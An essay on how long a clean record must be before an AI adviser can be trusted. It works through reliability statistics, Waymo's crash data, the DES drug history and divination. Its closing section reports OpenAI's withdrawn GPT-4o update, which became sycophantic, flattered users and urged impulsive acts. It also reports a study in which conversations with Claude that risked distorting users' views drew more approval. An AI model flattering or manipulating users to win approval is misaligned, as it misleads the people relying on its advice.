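In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a self-driving car would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as a human driver. American drivers had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the car would have to cover three divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death to show this with 95% confidence. To show that it was 20% safer than people, allowing for some deaths along the way, it would have to drive about five billion miles.

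Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, asked how the first figure changes if the assessor has other reasons to expect the car to be safe. Suppose its makers aimed to make it 100 times safer than a human driver, and the assessor is 90% sure before any road testing that they succeeded. Then 69 million miles without a death are enough. If the assessor is only 10% sure, it takes 476 million.

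An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets its target gives odds of 9 to 1. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the record only has to multiply the assessor's odds by 2.1. Driving 69 million miles without a death is enough, because a car that meets the target has a 99% chance of doing so, which is 2.1 times the 47% chance for a car no safer than a human. To reach the same 95%, a sceptic who starts from odds of 1 to 9 needs a record that multiplies them by 171, which takes far more driving.

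Zhao and colleagues call their method conservative because it interprets the assessor's doubts in the way that most reduces confidence in the car. If the car has missed its safety target, they assume that it is only just worse than a human driver, which is the hardest kind of bad car to detect because it goes longest without killing anyone.

The same method shows how much prior evidence is worth for an AI adviser. In the table, the developers aimed for one failure in 100,000 answers, and the assessor wants to be 95% sure the system fails less than once in 1,000.

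| Assessor's confidence, before the record, that the target was met | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 7,600 |
| 10% | about 5,200 |
| 50% | about 3,000 |
| 90% | about 750 |

The rule of three is therefore about right for someone who starts at even odds that the product is good. Someone with strong independent evidence that it is good needs only a quarter as long a record, and someone who thinks it is probably bad needs a record nearly twice as long or longer.

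Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90%, which they don't claim to have measured, could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check a simple device by ordinary methods even when they can't check the machine learning. A medical chatbot could have a similar backup, such as a short program that blocks any dose above the published maximum. This would be good evidence that the chatbot won't recommend a tenfold overdose, but it wouldn't show whether the drug was the right one.

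A developer's reputation is much weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced a very reliable product every time so far. If we know nothing else about the method, the chance that it succeeds again after *n* successes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five good products, that is 86%, well short of what an aircraft needs. This figure also holds only if the sixth product resembles the first five, and they point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

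In this method, even strong prior evidence can never support a claim that the car is better than its makers' target, however far the car drives. It also loses most of its value once people start dying. With 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires five billion miles to support the claim that the car is 20% safer than a human, while the conservative method, starting from 90% confidence, requires 79 billion. The assessor's earlier confidence no longer helps much because that many deaths are hard to reconcile with a car 100 times safer than a person.

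### Waymo's record

Self-driving cars have now covered almost the distance Kalra and Paddock asked for. By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American areas. Three months earlier, the total was 220 million miles, according to Waymo (2026). The company compares its cars' crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of who was at fault.

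| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | 82% fewer |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |

The difference in serious crashes is far too large to be luck. Even if Waymo's true rate would produce eight serious crashes over this distance rather than three, it would still be 86% below the human figure.

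Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three fatal accidents over that distance. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have slightly more than a 5% chance of having none, so even a record with no fatal accidents would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. At the pace of the second quarter of 2026, reaching five billion miles would take another 23 years, though the fleet is growing.

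The human figures come from police records and cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, except freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the number of human injury crashes because drivers fail to report about 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, Waymo would still have roughly three quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo itself says that no perfect comparison exists.

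Outsiders have checked part of Waymo's record. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published a study of 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, which left 22% of the 736 automated-vehicle crashes they reviewed. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

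The results differed a lot between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% above the human rate. A passenger in San Francisco who relied on the overall reduction of 68% would have been too optimistic.

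Critics question whether the average human driver is the right comparison. Some cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing new cars with expensive sensors to a national fleet full of old ones mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than a person, but it matters less to someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says company dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

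Empty cars may also make the injury figures look better. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty robotaxi has no occupant who could be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. This cannot explain the drop in pedestrian injuries, however, because pedestrians are outside the car either way.

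The most serious limit of Waymo's record is that its 95% reduction in serious crashes is measured against a human benchmark that leaves out freeways. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), the department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other markets too. The 95% figure could not have reassured the department much, since it didn't include a freeway comparison. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that software can be called reliable only in a particular environment.

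### When a million questions count as a few thousand

Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles that month, apparently its whole driverless fleet, for two faults in their shared software. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between the start of October and November 6, then three more on November 9. None of them caused a collision or an injury. The other recall followed a crash in May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer had waved the car to a stop, but it rolled forward once passing vehicles blocked its view of him.

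If one human driver forgets what a police officer's hand signal means, other drivers may still remember. Self-driving cars that run the same software all have the same faults, so their miles are not independent tests of how they respond to hand signals. Even millions of miles will not reveal a fault in that response if no officer was in the road.

The same problem affects an AI adviser. Suppose a million people ask a medical AI system questions spread evenly over 1,000 topics, and the system answers every question on a topic well if it understands the topic and badly if it doesn't. If its first answer about mixing alcohol with paracetamol is right, an assessor learns nothing from the next 999. A clean record of a million answers is then a clean record of only 1,000 topics. For a patient whose question is on a topic nobody has asked about, the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 3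 in 1,000, instead of 3 in a million.

Real topics won't divide so neatly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) measures partial dependence with a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz. The model adds one number to the failure rate *p*, the chance λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ is high, failures come in bursts with long clean stretches between them. When failures are rare, the chance of *n* clean demands in a row is about (1 − (1 − λ)*p*)^*n*, so *n* demands count as roughly *n*(1 − λ) independent ones.

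If λ is 0.99, the average burst is 100 failures long, and a million clean demands provide about as much evidence as 10,000 independent ones. The rule of three then supports a failure rate below 3 in 10,000. In the extreme case where λ is 1, every later demand has the same outcome as the first, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, however long the record is.

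An assessor cannot estimate λ from a failure-free record, because it has no failures to show whether they come in bursts, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons to expect bursts. A self-driving car may enter conditions in which it makes one mistake after another, and a program may keep failing after one failure corrupts its internal state. A chatbot could plausibly do the same in a long conversation, if an early mistake becomes the basis for later answers.

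Salako and Zhao also found that more good results can eventually make a cautious assessor less confident. In one of their examples, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that successes and failures tend to cluster. As the system handles more demands without failure, her confidence that it meets its target rises at first, then falls towards zero.

Any system that sometimes fails will probably do so if people test it long enough. After an enormous run without failures, an evaluator therefore has to take seriously the possibility that something about the testing hides them. Every question may have been easy, or the person marking the answers may have been unable to recognise a bad one.

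The fall comes from a worst-case calculation, which assumes the assessor's 5% doubt takes the most damaging form her evidence allows. Someone with good reason to think the questions were varied and the marking was sound can rule that form out. The result is best read as a reason to check the questions and the marking rather than as a forecast that long records will backfire.

If the software might be completely free of faults, confidence no longer collapses, but it can still level off below certainty. With a 70% prior chance of perfection and the same 5% doubt about clustering, Salako and Zhao's formula caps confidence at about 93%, however many demands the software then handles without failure. They accept that a simple nuclear protection system might be perfect, but not that driving software might be, and a chatbot that answers questions on any subject is even less likely to be.

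A few failures can therefore make a record more convincing. If an adviser has made three known mistakes on unrelated questions, its results aren't all good or all bad together, and the people marking the answers can evidently spot a bad one. In Salako and Zhao's calculations, confidence can then grow towards certainty again, but each additional failure greatly increases the number of good results needed, especially if it directly follows another.

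### How much is enough?

How long a track record someone should ask for depends on how much harm a failure would do. The first failure rate in the table below is an illustrative choice for mistakes that people can easily correct. The second comes from British nuclear guidance, which, according to Littlewood and Strigini, assumes that safety-critical software never does better than one failure in 10,000 demands. The third is the aircraft standard, with each hour of flight counted as one demand.

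| Stakes | Example of a failure | Acceptable failure rate | Clean independent demands for 95% confidence | If failures come in bursts of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A recipe that ruins dinner | 1 in 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| Serious | Advice that badly injures the person who follows it | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Catastrophic | An error that kills hundreds of people | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 300 billion |

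A popular chatbot could quickly collect the evidence needed for ordinary stakes, even with heavy clustering. The number of cases needed for serious stakes is still manageable, but someone has to find out what happened to tens of thousands of people, or millions, after they took the advice, which is much harder than counting answers. A single patient might accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury from a drug she badly needs, but a health service that gives the same advice to ten million people would have to expect 1,000 such injuries.

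A track record alone is of little use when failure would be catastrophic. If each demand is one flight hour, a single aircraft would need more than 340,000 years to complete three billion demands. When Littlewood and Strigini were writing, the authorities certified airliner software on evidence of good engineering practice and didn't ask for numerical proof of its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini think such evidence falls far short of the assurance needed, and prefer to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable.

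The main protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, runs on software and had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, according to Salako and Zhao. Its hardwired backup had a target of one in 10,000. If the two systems met these targets and failed independently, they would fail together only once in ten million demands, although engineers could test each target separately with tens of thousands of demands or fewer.

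An AI adviser's backup could be a pharmacist or a laboratory test. A second AI system would be cheaper, but it may fail on the same questions as the first. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions together improved reliability, but much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

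Suppose that 1% of medical questions are hard, and that each of three AI systems gets 90% of the hard ones wrong and all the others right. Each system then fails on 0.9% of questions. If their failures were independent, all three would be wrong together less than once in a million questions. Because they all fail on hard questions, they would instead be wrong together about once in 137, and a patient who consulted all three would probably be reassured by their agreement even when they were wrong.

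## Can a billion users make up for a few years?

Asking three AI systems the same question adds little evidence if they share the same mistakes. Following up more people who took the advice can add a lot, because each person's health or finances provide a new test of it. The Free Press Journal reports that, by OpenAI's count, more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, while a valley that salts its fish has perhaps a few thousand people at a time. The best argument for trusting a new AI system is that so many users can show within weeks what a small population might take centuries to find out.

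### How small a harm can a crowd reveal?

Suppose 10% of people with a sprained ankle are still limping after two weeks, and an AI system's advice raises this to 11%. An investigator compares *n* people who followed the advice with *n* who didn't. Luck alone will make the two groups differ, usually by about √(0.1879/*n*), which is called the standard error of the difference. Here 0.1879 is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89.

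She accepts a 5% chance of raising an alarm about harmless advice, so she ignores any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. She also wants an 80% chance of catching the harm if it is real, which requires the true difference to exceed that threshold by another 0.84. The one-point rise must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1879 / 0.01² ≈ 14,700

If one in 10,000 ChatGPT users asks about a sprained ankle in a given week, that is 120,000 people. The investigator could fill both groups in two days and have her answer two weeks later.

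Smaller harms need many more people, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

| Bad outcomes without the advice | With the advice | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 1.4 million |
| 10% | 10.01% | 141 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

Only a system with an enormous number of users could supply the number of people in the third row. Large numbers also let investigators look for many harms at once. Someone who checks 1,000 outcomes at the usual 5% level will get about 50 false alarms even if the advice is harmless. She needs a much stricter threshold to keep the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but this raises the number of people in the first row only to about 45,000.

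Selection is far slower because it depends on lost population growth rather than on the rate of bad outcomes. It would never remove advice that only causes a limp. If the bad outcome is death in childhood, and 89 children in 100 survive instead of 90, growth among followers of the advice falls by 1.1% per generation. At that rate, the ratio of followers to non-followers takes about 1,550 years to halve.

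The groups have to be alike in other ways, which a company can arrange by assigning versions to users at random. OpenAI already runs experiments on its users. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on two models it released in August, says that one of them did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. The company adds that its online experiments showed no rise in undesirable responses. It could judge responses as soon as the model produced them, but finding out whether any users later hurt themselves would take longer.

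### Diethylstilbestrol

Having more users does not shorten the time it takes for harm to appear. If some advice harms nobody in the first 15 years, there will be no cases to count after ten years, whether a thousand people follow it or a billion.

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. American doctors prescribed it to pregnant women between 1940 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labour. It reached an estimated 5 to 10 million Americans, counting both the women and the children they were carrying, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*. (The CDC, the American public health agency, gives the same estimate but dates the start to 1938.)

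DES did not prevent miscarriages, and doctors could find that out fairly quickly because a pregnancy lasts nine months. In 1953, William Dieckmann and his colleagues in Chicago reported a trial in which they gave about 1,600 pregnant women either DES or a dummy pill, which was enough women to show that the drug didn't work. Prescriptions fell as such results came in, but many doctors kept writing them.

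The worst harm was to the daughters. Exposure to DES in the womb can cause clear cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina and cervix that usually appears after the age of 14, according to an older fact sheet, *DES*. The first exposed daughters turned 14 in the mid-1950s. Before then, even perfect medical records on all of them would have shown almost no cases of this cancer.

Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at a Boston hospital saw several young women with this cancer, which was almost unknown at their age. Arthur Herbst and two colleagues compared eight patients with 32 women born at about the same time in the same hospitals. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, but none of the other 32 mothers had. Herbst's team published this in 1971, and the Food and Drug Administration soon told doctors to stop prescribing DES in pregnancy. European doctors continued until 1978.

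About 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer, roughly 40 times the usual risk. In 1998, the National Cancer Institute reported that researchers who followed 4,500 daughters from 1978 to 1992 had found three cases and no increase in other cancers. But the daughters were still fairly young. A study in 2021, half a century after the warning, found they had about twice the usual risk of pancreatic cancer.

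The cancer's latency accounts for about half of the 31 years between the first prescriptions and the discovery. The rest of the delay was probably because the cancer was rare and few people thought to ask what a patient's mother had taken 20 years earlier. About 8,500 daughters in each group would have been enough to detect the cancer, by the formula used for the sprained ankles, if somebody had followed them until they grew up.

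Doctors were also lucky that DES caused such an unusual disease. If it had instead raised the rate of a common one from 10% to 10.1%, it would have harmed just as many daughters, but an investigator would have needed 1.4 million in each group to detect the increase. The difficulty shows in studies of breast cancer, a common disease. American studies in 2006 and 2011 found that the daughters had about twice the normal risk after 40. A European study in 2010 found no increase, and a follow-up in 2019 found that the risk had lessened over time.

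A tradition would have done worse, because selection would have been slower than the doctors' counting, which took 31 years. Even if every case of the cancer had killed a young woman before she had children, the odds of the custom would have taken about 17,000 years to halve. DES did more damage to fertility, the kind of harm that selection removes best. By the age of 45, 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15% of other women. Selection would have been fastest if none of the infertile women had ever had a child. In that case, a people that gave DES to every pregnant woman would have lost about a fifth of its growth in each generation, and the odds of the custom would have halved in about 75 years.

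Large numbers help a little with slow harms, because the harm appears sooner in some people than in others. If a harm usually takes 20 years to appear, but one person in a million shows it within two years, ten million followers would produce about ten early cases, while a village would probably produce none. Someone would still have to recognize those ten cases as a warning.

Experiments on animals can save more time. Researchers have since developed a rodent model of exposure to DES in the womb that predicts many of its effects, and a mouse goes from birth to old age in about two years. But a result in mice applies to people only if the biology is similar enough, so anyone who relies on it is using an understanding of how the harm arises as well as a record of outcomes.

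Popularity also makes a delayed harm worse. Suppose that each year one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users takes up a new habit on its advice, and that the habit does no visible harm for 15 years. By then 18 million people would have taken it up, well above the highest estimate of how many people were exposed to DES in the United States.

### Waiting for a famine

Some harms appear quickly, but only in rare conditions. If an AI system advises farming families to sell their spare grain each autumn instead of storing it, they earn a little more every year until a famine comes, and then they starve. In a district with a 1% chance of famine each year, a three-year record has only about a 3% chance of including a famine, while a 500-year record almost certainly includes at least one.

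Here a large number of users can replace a long history, as long as they live in different places. In 100 districts whose famines occur independently, the chance of at least one famine is 63% within a year and 95% within three. The investigator would have to look at the district with the famine separately, because higher incomes in the other 99 would hide the deaths in the average.

A large number of users can't make up for a few years of testing if bad years strike everywhere at once. The eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 ruined harvests across Europe and North America the following year. Three years of records from every farm on Earth would probably include no such event, so the advice to sell spare grain could look excellent worldwide until a year like that made it disastrous.

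A long history doesn't guarantee that people have kept the right lesson either. Grain stores cost money and attract rats every year. Once everyone who remembers the last famine has died, young families may copy richer neighbours who live without grain stores. Even a custom that people keep may be too weak for the worst years, as happened with manioc during drought.

### When everyone follows the same advice

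In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the maize crop in the United States. Most of the country's maize carried the same inherited trait, which made hybrid seed cheaper to produce but left the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. Any farmer who compared the hybrid with his neighbour's maize in the 1960s had good reason to choose it, but the danger arose because so many farmers made the same choice.

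An AI system could cause harm by giving everyone the same advice, even if the advice is good for each person individually. A saver who takes her money out of a shaky bank is safer. But if many of the bank's customers ask the same chatbot on the same morning and withdraw their money on its advice, the bank can fail, and customers who never used the chatbot lose money too. Comparing users with non-users would not reveal this harm, because it falls on both.

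The comparison is then between whole societies. By the formula for the ankles, detecting the harm even from advice that raised a society's risk of collapse from 10% to 50% would take about 17 societies that followed the advice and 17 that didn't. If the whole world follows one system, there is one trial and nothing to compare it with, however many billions of people take part.

Tradition has an advantage over a shared AI system when it comes to collective harms. Neighbouring peoples followed different customs for centuries, so when one group's way of farming ruined its soil, others survived and their customs could spread. This advantage is limited, though, because selection between whole peoples was often weak.

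AI companies could recover some of this variety by releasing a system in some countries before others. They sometimes do this already for other reasons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe always-on agents that became available to some subscribers in September, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Such delays let investigators compare countries that have a system with countries that don't yet. But countries differ in many other ways, and detecting a harm that takes ten years to appear would require a ten-year delay.

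### Twenty-one days

All these calculations assume that the advice comes from a single unchanging system, but versions of the free ChatGPT, the one most people can use, last only weeks or months.

Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant became the default model for free users in December 2025. GPT-5.3 Instant had replaced it by the following spring, and GPT-5.5 Instant replaced that model on May 5, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). The table shows what came next.

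| Default model in free ChatGPT | Start of rollout, 2026 | Days until the next default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 5 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 6 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 8 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Luna, updated | October 29 | not yet known |

The first row contains two versions, because OpenAI upgraded GPT-5.5 Instant in June without renaming it (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's free GPT-5.5 model makes ChatGPT better at understanding context*). The October 29 update also kept the old name, although it made answers shorter and, in OpenAI's own tests, less accurate (Infobae, 2026, *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores*). Counting the June upgrade, free users had four versions in the 177 days from May 5 to October 29, or one every 44 days. At that pace, they would go through about 200 versions in a human generation of 25 years.

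Paying users can keep a model somewhat longer. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat on August 6 and will retire it from ChatGPT on December 23, less than five months later. Blake (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that OpenAI generally retires models once they are two generations old. Some users are already mourning GPT-5.6 Sol and say its replacement is worse.

A model spends even less time as the best available. OpenAI gave programmers and office workers GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and the improved GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. GPT-6.2 Sol followed on November 17, according to Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026). That same day, OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra, the larger model it had released about two and a half months earlier, in early September. A rival can overtake a model before OpenAI improves on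 it. On the day GPT-6 reached ChatGPT, Anthropic released a small model and claimed that it beat GPT-6 Luna on several tests.

If a billion people used the first GPT-6 Luna throughout the 21 days it was available, their use adds up to 57 million person-years. A people of 10,000 who follow a custom for 500 years accumulate only 5 million. But nobody used that version for more than three weeks. A harm that develops as slowly as konzo, a disease that appears after several weeks of eating badly processed manioc, would barely have had time to show.

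Investigators can keep following people after a version is retired, as they did with the daughters of women who took DES. But with a new version every 44 days, a harm that takes a year to appear comes to light about eight versions later. The evidence is still useful for judging the retired version's advice if newer versions still give it.

### Old evidence in a new world

Defenders of AI systems can reply that long records also go out of date. A custom that kept people healthy for 500 years, or about 20 generations, may have done so when crops and diseases were different and lives were shorter. If each generation has a 10% chance of a change that makes the old evidence irrelevant, the chance that none has occurred in those 20 generations is about 12%. On average, about the last eight generations of the record would still count.

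In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model of how such changes affect people who copy others. In a simple version, some people make the effort to work out the right behaviour for themselves, while the rest copy someone from the previous generation at random. With a 10% chance of change per generation, copiers behave correctly 89% of the time if only one person in ten copies. If nine in ten copy, they behave correctly 47% of the time, because most of them copy other copiers and few people have checked whether the behaviour still works.

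Copying takes less effort than learning for oneself, so in Rogers's model it spreads until copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves. At that point, the population is no better off on average than if nobody copied. A tradition can therefore be old and popular but still wrong. An AI system that learned from what people wrote could have the same weakness if its users stopped checking things and writing down what they found.

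Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda proposed a solution in 2007. In their model, people copy first, see whether the result is satisfactory, and work out something better only if it isn't. These critical copiers can do better than people who only copy or only learn for themselves. But a critical copier can reject a bad custom only if she notices the bad result in time, so the method doesn't help with something like DES.

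How well the reply works depends on the question. Advice about phone settings, prices or which antibiotic still works against a local infection can go out of date within months or years, so on those questions a good record from last month is worth more than one from the last century. Human kidneys and wombs change far more slowly, so old evidence about what poisons them stays relevant, if anyone collected it.

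Rapid change also doesn't make evidence about AI arrive any sooner. Suppose the conditions that matter for some advice change at random, on average once every ten years, and the advice's harm takes 20 years to appear. There is only a 14% chance that conditions will stay the same long enough to reveal the harm. Most of the time, neither an old tradition nor a new AI system could have a relevant record, and people would have to judge the advice by understanding how it might cause harm.

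### Which history reveals which harm

The table compares a custom that a few neighbouring peoples have followed for 500 years with an AI version that a billion people have used for two months. The entries for the AI version hold only if somebody counts its outcomes correctly. The entries for the custom show whether selection would tend to remove the practice even if nobody identified the harm. "Rare" covers both harms that affect few people and harms that occur only under unusual conditions.

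| Kind of harm | Example | 500 years of selection | Two months with a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, common, individual | A recipe makes one eater in ten sick overnight | Only if it costs lives or children, though cooks would notice | Yes, within days |
| Prompt, rare, individual | Two drugs taken together kill one person in 100,000 within a day | No, the loss is too small | Yes, once a few million people have taken them |
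| Delayed, common, individual | A remedy leaves one daughter in ten unable to have children | Partly, since the odds halve in about 165 years | No, not until the daughters grow up |
| Delayed, rare, individual | A remedy gives one daughter in 1,000 cancer | Hardly at all | No, not until the daughters grow up |
| Prompt, common, collective | Every driver takes the same shortcut and the road jams | No, but drivers would notice | The jam is obvious, but comparing users with non-users hides its cause |
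| Prompt, rare, collective | Every farm plants the same maize and a new fungus arrives | Sometimes, if neighbours planted something else | Only if the fungus arrives in those two months |
| Delayed, common, collective | Every farm irrigates in a way that slowly fills the soil with salt | Sometimes, if neighbours farmed differently | No |
| Delayed, rare, collective | Every household gives up its grain store and famine comes 60 years later | Sometimes, if famines recur and some peoples kept their stores | No |

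## Are the outcomes seen and counted correctly?

A billion users can reveal a harm within days only if the bad outcomes are recorded. When they aren't, advisers can keep a good reputation for thousands of years, as diviners have. People have asked diviners why a child is ill or when to attack an enemy, and the diviners have looked for the answers in bones, birds or stars. Their clients couldn't check the grounds for these answers any better than a patient can check a chatbot's. But unlike manioc processing, which removes a real poison, reading the cracks in a burnt bone reveals nothing about why a child is ill.

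### How diviners kept their reputation

Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, argue that people use divination mostly because they want accurate information, whereas many anthropologists have explained it as a way to calm nerves, settle disputes or justify a ruler's power. Greek generals repeated their divinations before important decisions, which would have been pointless after a favourable sign if they only wanted to raise morale. Among the Yi of south-western China, a diviner reads the bubbles around an egg yolk to find out which animal to sacrifice for a sick person. A doubtful client can then go to a second diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks to see whether the sacrifice will work.

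The second reading compares one diviner's answer with another's. Although this feels like a test, neither diviner checks the answers against what happened to earlier patients. When the researchers asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic work, the average answer was 64% of the time, and only 9% said never.

Hong and Henrich built a simulation to see how such beliefs could last. Each generation learns from what the previous one did and reported, then from its own experience. Nobody checks whether the practice does better than chance, so if a sick man recovers on his own after a sacrifice, people credit the sacrifice. They overestimate the practice even more when some failures go unreported. The researchers say failures go unreported in real life because diviners advertise their successes, clients remember results that fit what they already believed, and a person who talks about a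 failure may seem to be breaking a social norm. People also blame failures on a badly performed ritual or an unskilled diviner, so the method keeps its reputation.

Beliefs also depended on how strongly people expected the practice to work before they had any evidence. In one set of simulations it worked 10% of the time, but average belief settled between 11% and 34%, depending on those expectations. Experience never removed this effect because each generation started with the same expectations.

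People can also misread each other's behaviour. In the simulation, someone uses a practice if the benefit, multiplied by how likely she thinks it is to work, is greater than the cost. If recovery is worth ten times the diviner's fee, a client who thinks the diviner is right only 15% of the time will still pay, and neighbours who see her pay may take her for a firm believer. Asking a chatbot costs almost nothing, so its popularity is even weaker evidence that its users find it accurate.

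### When three failures in four go missing

Suppose 200 couples ask a diviner whether their unborn child is a boy or a girl. He guesses, and is right for 100 of them, who all tell their neighbours. Of the other 100, 75 keep quiet because they feel foolish or think they misheard him, and 25 complain. The village hears of 125 predictions, of which 100 were right, so he seems to be right 80% of the time when he is right only half the time.

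If *s* is the true success rate and *q* is the share of failures that people report, the success rate appears to be

*s* / (*s* + *q*(1 − *s*))

Asking more couples doesn't help. With two million couples the village would still arrive at 80%, and would be more certain of it.

If a system rarely fails and users report a fraction *q* of its failures, its apparent failure rate is about *q* times the true one. Under the rule of three, *n* answers with no reported failure then count as only *qn* answers. If users report one failure in four, 3,000 answers without a complaint support a failure rate below 1 in 250, instead of 1 in 1,000. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of how often harmful reactions to medicines are reported to official systems, and found that a median of 94% went unreported. If only 6% of an AI adviser's failures were reported, the same 3,000 answers would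 support a rate below 1 in 60.

An assessor who knows *q* can correct for it, as Waymo does for the injury crashes that human drivers don't report. But no one can work out *q* from a record with no reported failures. To find it, someone has to pick from all users at random and ask how things turned out. If 300 users chosen this way all did well, that supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, without any assumption about who complains.

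Missing reports can make an adviser's record look worse as well as better. People are often more likely to complain about a ruined dinner than to praise a good one, so a recipe service may look worse than it is. The record is most likely to be too favourable when the user doesn't recognise the harm, is ashamed of it or has died.

### The update that users liked

Companies often have no record of outcomes and use approval instead. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update did well in the company's own tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

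OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how. OpenAI scores a model's responses in training with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes, as an early assessment, that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

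Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests and gave the new model to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these impressions and released the model.

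The update reached everyone by April 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday and finished about a day later. According to the second account, the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

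A larger trial would not have prevented this, because the users accurately reported that they liked the answers, and ten times as many users would have shown the same thing more precisely. The testers' evidence was statistically much weaker, but it was about the right question.

Users' approval can also be a poor guide to outcomes in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where both lead researchers worked. They used an automated classifier to look for conversations that might distort a user's view of reality, replace her moral judgement or lead her to act against her own values. The most common type of severe risk appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got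 a thumbs-up more often than average.

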